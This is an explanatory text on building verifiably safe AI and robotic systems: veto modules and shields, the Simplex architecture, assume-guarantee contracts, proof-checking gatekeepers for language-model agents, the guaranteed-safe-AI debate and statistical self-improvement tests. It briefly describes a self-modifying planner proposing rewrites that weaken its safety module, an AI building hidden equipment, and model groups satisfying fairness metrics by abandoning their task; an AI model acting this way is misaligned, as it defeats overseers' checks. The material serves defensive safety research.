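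Hard constraints also keep the safety proof independent of the utility estimates. If the robot may choose only among routes proved safe, overestimating the number of parcels can make it less useful but not less safe. With a weighted sum, the same mistake can send it through B. If the shortcut delivers 7 parcels, its score is 5 and the detour is better, but a robot that expects 9 will take the shortcut.

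Requiring zero risk may rule out every option for a physical machine. A designer can instead cap the chance of a violation at, say, one in a million, and maximise utility among the options that stay below the cap. The cap should cover the robot's whole working life, since a small risk on each trip adds up over thousands of trips. A proof that the robot respects the cap would depend on estimated probabilities, whereas the proof for the four rooms needed only the floor plan.

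## Building a safe system from separately verified parts

In the 2013 discussion between Steinhardt and Fallenstein, another participant described a robot arm in a box with cooking tools, ingredients for a cake, and a button that kills a puppy. The owners want a good cake, but they care more about the puppy. The robot's software therefore has a planning module, which proposes courses of action, and a "puppy safety module", which vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. If the safety module can't predict where a thrown spoon would bounce, it vetoes the throw.

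The safety module is a veto module, meaning it can block the planner's actions but doesn't choose the goals. The participant stipulated that the goddess Athena had debugged the module and checked the compilers, the operating system and the hardware. If the design works, the puppy is safe whether the planner is brilliant, broken or malicious, so engineers only have to verify the safety module and its connection to the arm.

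### A guarantee for every planner

Write M[p] for the system that combines a veto module M with a planner p. The guarantee sought is:

for every planner p, M[p] meets the safety specification

This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because M never has to work out what p would do if left alone. It only judges one proposed action at a time. The proof is the induction on recoverable states from the discussion of fallbacks, and it needs four conditions:

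1. Every action the planner can take passes through the module.
2. The module's model includes every outcome an approved action can really have.
3. A safe fallback is available whenever the module blocks an action.
4. The planner can't alter the module.

Each condition can fail in the kitchen. The planner might control a fan that the module doesn't know about. The model might cover the arm's movements but not the possibility that a cake tin the arm leaves on a wobbly shelf could fall on the button an hour later. Cutting the power is a bad fallback if the arm is holding a heavy pan over the button.

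"Non-negligible" also needs a numerical definition. As with the delivery robot, the cap on risk should cover the kitchen robot's whole working life, because small risks from individual plans add up.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider a harder case, in which an AI agent repeatedly instructs a computer to run programs and a filter must stop every program that behaves like a known dangerous one. By Rice's theorem, no filter can recognise exactly these programs. Even if the agent's memory and running time are limited, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible context. For a context of 20 entries with ten possible values each, this takes more than 10²⁰ trials.

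The kitchen module avoids this problem because, like the seal around arbitrary programs discussed earlier, it guards the forbidden act itself.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general design of this kind called the Simplex architecture. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other, according to Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised.

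Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified BubbleSort, a simple and slow program, but can't verify a complicated fast one. They can still use the fast program as follows:

1. A verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the list but not change, add or delete any item.
2. When the fast program finishes, the guard goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
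3. If the list is out of order, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, BubbleSort sorts the list.

Without the restriction in step 1, the fast program could return a list of zeros, which is also in order. With it, the system returns the right answer whatever fast program is used, and Sha notes that even a person sorting by hand could replace that program. His design also guarantees usefulness. If BubbleSort takes 10 seconds and the fast program's time limit is 1 second, an answer arrives after about 11 seconds at worst, plus the time for the check. Replacing BubbleSort with a faster verified program would shorten the worst-case time.

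Checking a steering command is harder than checking a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. A Simplex system has a complex controller, a simple safety controller, and switching logic that chooses between them. The switching logic lets a command through, even a poor one, if the safety controller could still recover from the resulting state.

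Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle while the normal controller is flying it.

He lists three properties to verify: the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple component works despite the faults under consideration, and the simple component runs on time. Timing is easy to overlook, but a planner that uses up all the processor's time could keep the safety controller from running without changing its code.

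The difficult part is usually the switching logic. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the system calculates the region a vehicle could reach. It switches to the safety controller if this region touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

Switching too readily is a problem in the traditional design because the safety controller then stays in charge forever. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to hand control back to the neural controller, which they retrain while the system runs so that it makes fewer unsafe choices. They tested the design on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

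The safety controller doesn't always need to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during the run can replace that proof. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

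Researchers still recommend the design for systems with learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it as the runtime layer, because testing and verification beforehand can't guarantee that a system will encounter only what its designers anticipated.

### Computing a shield

In a Simplex system, somebody has to design the safety controller and the switching logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) instead describes how to compute an equivalent veto module, called a shield, from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The shield guards a program that learns by trial and error.

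One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a finite model that allows everything the tank might really do.
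2. Mark the bad states, here levels below 1 litre or above 99 litres and any breach of the three-second rule.
3. Remove every state in which, whatever the program does, the tank might end up in a state already marked or removed. Repeat until nothing more has to go.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

For the tank, step 3 works backwards from the limits. While the valve has to stay open, the level can rise by 2 litres per second, and while it has to stay closed, the level can fall by 1 litre per second:

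| Seconds before the valve may change | Highest safe level if open | Lowest safe level if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4. At 94 litres, nothing has gone wrong yet, but opening the valve would commit the program to three seconds of inflow, which could raise the level to 100. The full calculation covers 602 states and takes less than a second.

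Step 3 ends because there are finitely many states to remove. Each remaining state has at least one permitted action, so if the tank starts in one of these states, the shield always has an action to allow. The shield can either give the learning program a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the program chooses it.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then make a violation unavoidable. The shield therefore vetoes more actions when the model is cruder, and the guarantee no longer holds if the model is false. For example, if 3 litres per second could flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102.

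They tested shields in four settings. In two small grid worlds, only robots without a shield received penalties. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. In the tank, programs learned the best policy with or without a shield, but they learned it sooner with one. These results are encouraging, but the environments were simple, and in the grid worlds the model was exact.

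The shield has to stay in place after training. A program whose unsafe choices are always replaced may never learn to avoid them, so it could make those choices once the shield is removed.

### When the planner may rewrite the code

The kitchen robot's cakes are mediocre, and reinforcement learning doesn't help much. Somebody suggests letting the planner edit a copy of the robot's code and eventually replace the whole program with it. The safety module still has to approve the replacement, but the planner may propose anything, including a version that weakens or removes the module. The participant asked whether this robot would be dangerous, or safe but unable to improve. He also asked whether the module would approve replacing a bubble sort with merge sort, a faster method.

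If the module treats a rewrite like any other plan, the puppy stays safe. The module has to check everything the new program might do, and it vetoes the rewrite if it can't rule out that the program will press the button. But it may then reject almost every rewrite, because it can't predict all the plans a new planner will make.

Dividing the system into two components makes many rewrites much easier to approve. Suppose the sorting routine belongs to the planner. The guarantee already covers every planner, so nobody has to prove that the new routine sorts correctly. A bug in merge sort may spoil the cakes, but it won't harm the puppy. The module only has to check that the rewrite stays within the planner's part of the memory and gives the planner no new way to move the arm or interfere with the module.

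If the safety module uses the sorting routine, the rewrite needs an equivalence proof like the one described earlier, plus a proof that merge sort finishes in time. The module's verdicts then stay the same, so the old safety proof still applies.

A new safety module is different because it is meant to give different verdicts. If it is stricter, it is enough to prove that it approves nothing the old one would reject, provided that the fallback still works. But a module with a better model of bouncing spoons will approve some throws that the old one vetoed, and the proof then has to show that those throws are safe. If the new module relies on its own proofs, the old one has to accept them, which Löb's theorem makes hard to justify.

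The robot can therefore improve a great deal without changing its safety module, because it can learn any recipe the module can recognise as safe. But if the best cakes require tossing the dough, the robot will never make them.

Another participant argued that a self-modifying system could test its successors in simulation instead of relying on proofs about them. This seems a good way to choose a planner, since the only loss from a misleading simulation is some cake. It is a weaker basis for replacing the safety module, because the new module may wrongly approve a plan that the simulation never tried.

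### Vetoes that block everything

A module that vetoes every plan also meets the safety guarantee. This can happen unintentionally if, under the module's model, any movement might shake the wobbly shelf, because the arm can then never move. A planner can also get stuck by repeatedly proposing the same forbidden plan. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the learning program rank its preferred actions so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

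Some vetoes happen only because the module couldn't find a safety proof in time. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) make the agent responsible for finding the proof, much as proof-carrying code makes the program's producer responsible. Before each use of a tool, the agent must submit a proof that the action respects an agreed set of rules, and a trusted program called the Airlock checks the proof before allowing the action.

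In the running example, a travel agency's AI agent books a family's holiday. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. No proof exists because the hotel has no rating yet, so the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent then finds a hotel rated 8, proves that booking it follows the rules, and books it. Later, the Airlock rejects an attempt to send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the agent's motives or the fraud to make these rejections.

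The guarantee holds for every agent, but an agent that can't find proofs won't get anything done. The session is only an illustration, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave the practical evaluation to later work. They recommend reporting completed tasks alongside violations and rejected requests, so that rejecting everything can't count as a success. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which groups of language models satisfied fairness metrics by abandoning their task.

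Approving some plans isn't enough to make the system useful either. A module that protects only the puppy would let the planner burn all the flour, making a cake impossible. As with the robot in four rooms, preventing this requires rules that keep the goal achievable.

### Contracts between components

A veto module works alone, but many systems have several components that act at the same time. Suppose a tank can take at most 1 unit of inflow per step, and two controllers can each add at most 0.6 units. Either controller can be proved safe on its own, because 0.6 is less than 1. Together they can add 1.2 units, enough to overflow the tank. Each proof depends on the assumption that nothing else is filling the tank, which is false when both controllers are connected.

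A contract states such assumptions explicitly. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs. A component fulfils the contract if A implies G. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a customer-service agent assumes that another service gives it valid authorization information and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorized limit. If the information is wrong, the agent may issue an excessive refund without breaking its contract.

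For the tank, each controller only has to guarantee that it adds at most 0.5 units per step, which keeps the total to at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Engineers can check each controller against its own limit without looking at the other's code.

They could also give each controller a veto module that keeps the tank safe whatever the other controller does. But if the other might add 0.6 units, each module has to limit its own controller to 0.4, so the total never exceeds 0.8. The contract makes the remaining 0.2 units available because each controller can rely on the other to limit what it adds.

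*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a starker example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is for both to choose 1. The team earns the most if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0, which rules out the best option even though it is safe. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

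They tested this in six simulated environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. Until the team reaches its goal, the runner must always have a way back, so it has to keep out of the doorways unless the others promise to stay on their plates. In three of the environments, including this one, no set of independent vetoes could enforce the chosen safety rule. Where independent vetoes did work, agents using contracts earned more reward and did nearly as well as a central controller.

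### Promises that depend on each other

The simplest rule for combining contracts works in one direction:

- Component 1 guarantees G if A holds.
- Component 2 guarantees H if G holds.
- Together, they guarantee H if A holds.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) builds shields for several agents from a chain of such contracts. Its example is a line of cars under adaptive cruise control. According to Adalat and colleagues, the method needs a fixed order in which each agent relies only on the guarantees of earlier agents.

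Promises that depend on each other are more dangerous. Suppose each tank controller promises only that it will never add more than 0.5 units if the other controller never does. These promises don't guarantee that either controller stays within 0.5. If both add 0.6 units at every step, the tank overflows, but neither has broken its promise, because each promise applies only if the other controller stays within the limit.

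A small change to the wording fixes this. Each controller now guarantees that it will stay within 0.5 units at any given step if the other has stayed within 0.5 units at every earlier step. Step 1 has no earlier steps, so both controllers must stay within the limit there. This satisfies the condition for step 2, so both must stay within the limit at that step too. By induction, neither ever exceeds 0.5 units.

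The argument needs a delay between one controller's action and the other's response. If each controller had to stay within the limit only when the other did so at the same moment, both could exceed it together without either breaking its guarantee. *VACS* (2026), which gives each agent in a group a shield that relies on the other shields, therefore requires the agents to act in synchronised rounds. Its guarantees don't cover agents that update at different times.

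Induction over time doesn't justify circular promises about liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. Suppose two backup servers each promise to copy a file eventually if the other eventually does. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises, and there is no first step at which either one fails. To guarantee that the file gets copied, at least one server has to promise to copy it unconditionally.

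Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together. They calculate the set of joint states from which every combination of individually permitted actions fulfils all the promises and keeps the system in the set. If the system starts in this set, it stays there, so the agents can safely rely on one another without communicating during the run.

### Replacing one part

The proof that the tank is safe relies only on the two contracts, not on how either controller works. The engineers can therefore replace one controller with a neural network followed by a limiter that reduces any output above 0.5 units to 0.5. They only have to verify the limiter, and the tank proof doesn't change.

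In general, a replacement must work under the old assumptions and keep the old promises. Suppose two controllers have each promised to add no more than 0.5 units. A replacement for one of them is acceptable if it never adds more than 0.4, but not if it stays within 0.5 only when the other stays within 0.3, because the other has promised only 0.5. A self-modifying system can use the same rule in its acceptance check and approve most rewrites one component at a time.

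Changing the contracts themselves takes more care. Suppose the engineers want to change the limits from 0.5 units each to 0.7 for the first controller and 0.3 for the second. Both the old and new limits total 1, but if the engineers raise the first limit before lowering the second, the controllers may briefly add 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 units. Lowering the second limit first keeps the total at or below 1. Adalat and colleagues avoid such problems by changing contracts only between training episodes.

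Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general theorem about reusing proofs in this way. Each module comes with a proof that its records remain true of the outside world. A payment module, for example, records each payment instruction before sending it, because the provider may charge the account before any confirmation arrives. If running one module never causes a change that another module's proof rules out, the proofs remain valid together, so modules such as payment and booking don't need a new proof for each combination.

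The overall rule still needs its own argument. If two payment providers share a family's budget of 2,000 euros, each can stay below 2,000 while together they exceed it. The family stays within its budget if the modules guarantee that charges never exceed the recorded amounts, and those amounts never add up to more than 2,000 euros.

Old code can make a new record false even if it never touches that record. Suppose the travel system gains a list of completed purchases. An entry that means "the hotel confirmed this booking" stays true after a cancellation, but if it means "the hotel is holding this room", the existing cancellation routine can make it false without changing the list. The engineers therefore have to check the old routine against what the new entries mean.

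### Where composition fails

Safe components can form an unsafe system, according to several recent papers. Franco and Gershenson state that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities. For example, if one agent has an encrypted file and the other has the key, together they can read the file.

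That paper concludes that no architecture that validates components individually and then combines them has a formal guarantee of safety, however carefully people design the components. This is true if the validation ignores how the components interact. With contracts, engineers still examine each component separately, but they also have to show that the contracts are compatible and together imply that the whole system is safe. For instance, a contract might require the agent with the key never to share it. Using contracts can be difficult with language models, whose interactions are hard to describe in advance, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible.

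A component can fulfil a probabilistic contract in most runs and still often fail when its assumption holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for systems with learned components, estimates the probability that a run satisfies "A implies G", where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. If two components each fulfil their contracts in 99 per cent of the system's runs, both do so in at least 98 per cent, even if their failures are related. But a run also fulfils the contract whenever the assumption is false. If a component's assumption holds in only 10 per cent of runs, and the component meets its guarantee in half of those, it still fulfils its contract in 95 per cent of all runs.

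Confidentiality can disappear when two harmless components run together. Suppose a backup program encrypts a secret bit with a random bit r. It publishes r if the secret is 0 and the opposite of r if the secret is 1. A debugging tool publishes the random bits that the program used:

| Secret | r | Backup program publishes | Debugging tool publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
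| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever the secret is, each component publishes 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so neither output alone reveals anything about it. But anyone who sees both outputs can work out the secret, which is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they differ. The backup program's contract must include the assumption that nobody else publishes r.

Replacing a component can break confidentiality even if the new version does only what the specification allows. Suppose a specification lets a program publish either 0 or 1 as a status code. If engineers replace a version that picks the code by coin toss with one that always publishes a secret bit, the program leaks the secret but still meets the specification. The refinement argument used for seL4 preserves any requirement that can be checked on each run separately. Confidentiality depends on how different runs compare,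 so the engineers have to state it in the contract and prove it again for each replacement.

Information can also leak through a channel the contracts don't cover. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent may send everything it sees to an outside company that runs its language model. That company then receives the family's travel details, even if the Airlock has checked every booking and payment.

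## Specifications, world models and learned components

Suppose somebody proves that a backup program never deletes the last copy of a file, but the program keeps both copies on one disk. If the disk fails, the file is lost even though the program met its specification. The owners wanted their files to survive, but the specification didn't require that. The engineers could require copies on two disks, but proving that files survive would then need an assumption about the world, such as that two disks never fail on the same day, and a fire could make that false. Like the seL4 proof, this proof would also depend on the compiler and hardware working correctly.

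Checking the proof again won't reveal any of these gaps, because they lie outside it. Tests on the real machine can expose a faulty compiler or chip. Facts missing from the world model are harder to find, because the testers have often overlooked them too. People usually notice a wrong specification only when they dislike the result.

### A robot in a corridor

One missing fact can ruin a guarantee completely. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, 10 steps from a room B that it must never enter. Every second it moves one step away from B with probability 2/3, or one step towards B with probability 1/3. Give each position the number 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance to B. The average of this number after one move is:

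(2/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ + (1/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵈ

So the number doesn't rise on average, and it equals 1 at B. By Ville's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. The robot's chance of ever entering B is therefore at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, however long it walks.

If there is a wall two steps behind the robot, and the robot stays in place whenever it tries to walk through it, the robot can no longer drift further away than that. It keeps getting new chances at an unlucky run towards B, so it will enter B with probability 1, after a little under seven hours on average. The earlier calculation is correct for a corridor with no wall, but it does not apply to this one.

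### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that only proof can guarantee control over artificial general intelligence. They reason that a system can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. Even a system that nobody understands could be made to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

They would require the same of equipment. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all of them.

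*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives a general definition. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

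A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, such as the robot's 1 in 1,024, counts as a guarantee even though it doesn't prove zero risk. The world model can be incomplete as long as it has enough detail for the specification and the intended use. Where feasible, it should allow for more than can really happen, as the three-class model of the backup program did.

Most of the controversy is about the words "relative to the world model." A verifier using a model of the corridor that left out a wall would have certified the robot.

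### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argued in an online debate with the advocates that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof-based guarantee for any machine in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, for which engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to exhaustively check part of the landing computer's design. This gave no assurance against a short circuit or a bad landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave most of that risk.

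Dickson presents the advocates as promising failure rates of zero. This fairly describes some of Tegmark and Omohundro's claims, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a more modest definition. Still, a bound of one in a million also has to come from a model, so his doubts about models apply equally to it.

Biology is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Dickson replies that a leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar criticism in a talk, and compares what such proposals need to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

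A safety proof may not need a simulation of the body, though. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list would be fairly easy to verify. But somebody would have to know that every listed sequence is harmless, and the machine would refuse most of the new sequences that researchers want it to make. Crude admission rules limit the usefulness of ordinary programs in the same way, probably on a smaller scale.

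*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a different worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant after the next revision of physics. In the debate with Dickson, Omohundro maintained that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. Another participant doubted this and said that nobody could predict from quantum field theory how water freezes under pressure without having seen it happen. Engineers derive useful models from the basic laws by using measurements and approximations that hold only for particular applications.

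That seems a more serious problem for safety proofs than a future revision of physics, since unknown physics played no part in the robot's entering B.

Omohundro responds to claims that verification is impossible in general by arguing that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He also described his aim more narrowly than some of his critics had understood it. He wants infrastructure that an AI system can't successfully attack, with no security holes in its software and no hardware that leaks secret keys.

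One participant's example shows how much this helps. Suppose a program sends a series of innocent-looking requests to a database server on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. Proving beforehand that the program is harmless would require a description of every other system it might disturb. It is much easier to prove that the server behaves correctly whatever requests it receives, because that mainly requires the server's own code.

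The attacker could still go elsewhere. Another participant pointed out that an AI system might build its own equipment in a hidden location, and Omohundro agreed that the problem could be huge.

The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a PhD mathematician by 2026. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would help with models and specifications. Both have been roughly right so far. As described earlier, AI agents now produce many proofs cheaply but are much less reliable at writing specifications.

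### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024, at first with Dalrymple as programme director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that ARIA no longer saw much point in building specialised AI systems to use its verification tools, because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million originally meant for fine-tuning models went to the tools instead. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting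 with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has become a technical advisor.

The new focus is close to Omohundro's narrower aim. At least for now, it no longer includes having every powerful AI system work behind a proof checker.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will increasingly have to trust specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore plans tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also plans to monitor whether observations fit the world model while a system runs. This monitoring would help the robot in the corridor, which would probably bump into the wall within seconds and could then stop long before it reached B.

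One kind of specification in the thesis caps the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. As in the hospital example, the designers would have to decide whether "nothing" means an idle system or no system at all.

Ammann also discusses Dickson's question of how a customer can know that a proof describes the machine they have. A back door or a manufacturing defect wouldn't appear in the proof. She mentions secure supply chains and confidential computing as partial answers that need further work.

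### Verifying a neural network

A neural network adds a difficulty of its own, because nobody wrote its rules. Its behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusted, and there may be billions of them. It is still a mathematical function, however, so a verifier can reason about it. Here is a tiny network that turns a sensor reading x between 0 and 1 into an amount of water:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

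inflow = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the inflow must never exceed 1. A quick method works out the range of each part separately. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, it finds that the inflow lies between −1 and 2. The verifier must therefore return "unknown". The method ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x, just as the class "many" leaves out the exact number of copies.

An exact method splits the problem into cases by which units are on, meaning their value is above 0. If x is at most 0.5, h₂ is 0 and the inflow is 2x, which is at most 1. If x is above 0.5, both units are on and the inflow is 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. The inflow never exceeds 1 in either case, so the network is safe.

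This took two cases, but n units of this kind can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one even for a few hundred units. Many combinations can't occur, and a verifier can mix the two methods to avoid checking most of the others, but the worst case is still infeasible.

Writing a specification can be harder than checking that a network meets it. "Inflow at most 1" is a formula about the network's output, but nobody knows how to write "recognise every pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. An engineer can specify that slightly changing each pixel must not change the label, but proving this doesn't show that the original label was right.

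Ammann thinks a direct proof of stability may be too difficult for a network that controls a power grid. She proposes neural certificates instead. The numbers 2⁻ᵈ were a certificate for the corridor robot, since anyone could check the bound by averaging over one move. Nobody could write such numbers by hand for a complicated system, but a second network might learn to produce them. Another kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, assigns each state a number that falls as the system runs, which shows that the system settles down.

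Certificates of this kind make the search easier, and a sound checker won't accept an invalid one. The checker still has to confirm the condition at every state, not just those seen in training. If the certificate is a network, this again requires bounding a network's output. Ammann says the programme intends to build the infrastructure for this. In the meantime, engineers can often avoid verifying the learned component by putting a verified limiter or shield behind it.

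### Certificates from statistics

Most changes to learned systems come with no proof. Developers train a new version, see that it does better on some test, and adopt it. This is risky for a system that proposes its own changes, because if it tries often enough, a useless change will eventually pass by chance. If 20 useless changes each have a 5 per cent chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

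The Gödel machine required a proof that a rewrite was useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace that proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of error over the machine's whole life. The procedure is as follows:

1. Propose changes by any method, and screen them on development data.
2. Choose a candidate, and freeze it together with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
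3. Set aside part of the error budget for this test before seeing any of its results.
4. Compare the two versions on newly drawn data, and adopt the candidate only if it passes.
5. Record the test and the budget it used, even if the candidate failed.

Step 4 uses new data because the system picked the candidate partly for doing well on the development data. Some of that success was probably luck, so testing on the same examples again would likely overstate how well the candidate performs.

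Let δ be the error budget for the whole sequence, and αₜ the chance of wrongly passing a useless candidate at test t. The chance of ever making such a mistake is at most the sum of the αₜ, even if the tests influence one another. A schedule from the original version of the work is:

αₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

These values add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With δ = 0.05, the schedule gives:

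| Test | Allowed chance of error | Budget used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 0.0304 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.0380 |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0414 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0471 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0497 |

The system can therefore keep testing indefinitely without exceeding 5 per cent, but each test is stricter than the last. The later experiments instead use δ/[t(t + 1)], which starts at 0.025 and falls to about 0.00045 by the tenth test, slightly less strict than the earlier formula at that point.

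In one of their tests, the system starts with 1 unit of play money and bets a fifth of its current total on the candidate in each comparison. The total is multiplied by 1.2 if the candidate wins and by 0.8 if the current version wins. The candidate passes if the total reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the total doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever passing is at most α. In the first test of the schedule above, the candidate needs about 33 units, which it can reach with 20 straight wins. In the tenth, it needs about 3,290 units, or 45 straight wins.

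Real improvements can easily fail such a test. With at most 512 comparisons available, a candidate that wins 55 per cent of them passes 28.7 per cent of the time if the allowed error is 0.05, but only 4.6 per cent of the time at the tenth test of the newer schedule. The low pass rate at the tenth test is partly due to the particular bet, but no test that strict could pass the candidate more than 14.6 per cent of the time with that much data.

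### What the experiments showed

Wu and colleagues first let a program adjust its own settings for calculating areas under curves, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted any change that looked better in eight quick comparisons, 76.5 per cent of runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, no run included such a change and the final success rate was 77.7 per cent instead of 75.8, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5 per cent test at each step, with no lifetime budget, also let through no mistakes, and it did very slightly better than the error budget with fewer comparisons.

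In simulated trajectories with noisier evidence, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the stricter tests also rejected useful changes, which made the final results worse. The lifetime guarantee does not seem worthwhile, at least for harmless changes.

A small experiment tested the procedure on a learned image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate in the confirmation test, and the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but in 25,000 new comparisons it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the system kept the current version. Two tests are too few to show how often the procedure goes wrong over a long run. Wu and colleagues no longer count their earlier learning results as certified.

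They also prove a limit on how long such a system can improve. If every test has the same cap on the amount of new data, as in their simulations, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. The theorem gives no estimate of when it will stop in practice. By contrast, the tank controller kept moving its threshold towards 8, and a single proof covered infinitely many changes.

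### Improvement on a measure is not safety

The certificate is about a score that somebody chose. Like the Gödel machine's proof of higher utility, it doesn't establish that the new version is safe, even if the score measures safety. Wu and colleagues say that their result doesn't bound rare catastrophic losses.

Testing directly for safety takes a great deal of data. To be 95 per cent confident that accidents happen in fewer than one run in a million, a developer needs about three million independent runs with no accident. The test runs also have to resemble the conditions the system will meet later. If they all take place in a corridor without a wall, adding more of them won't show how the system behaves when there is one.

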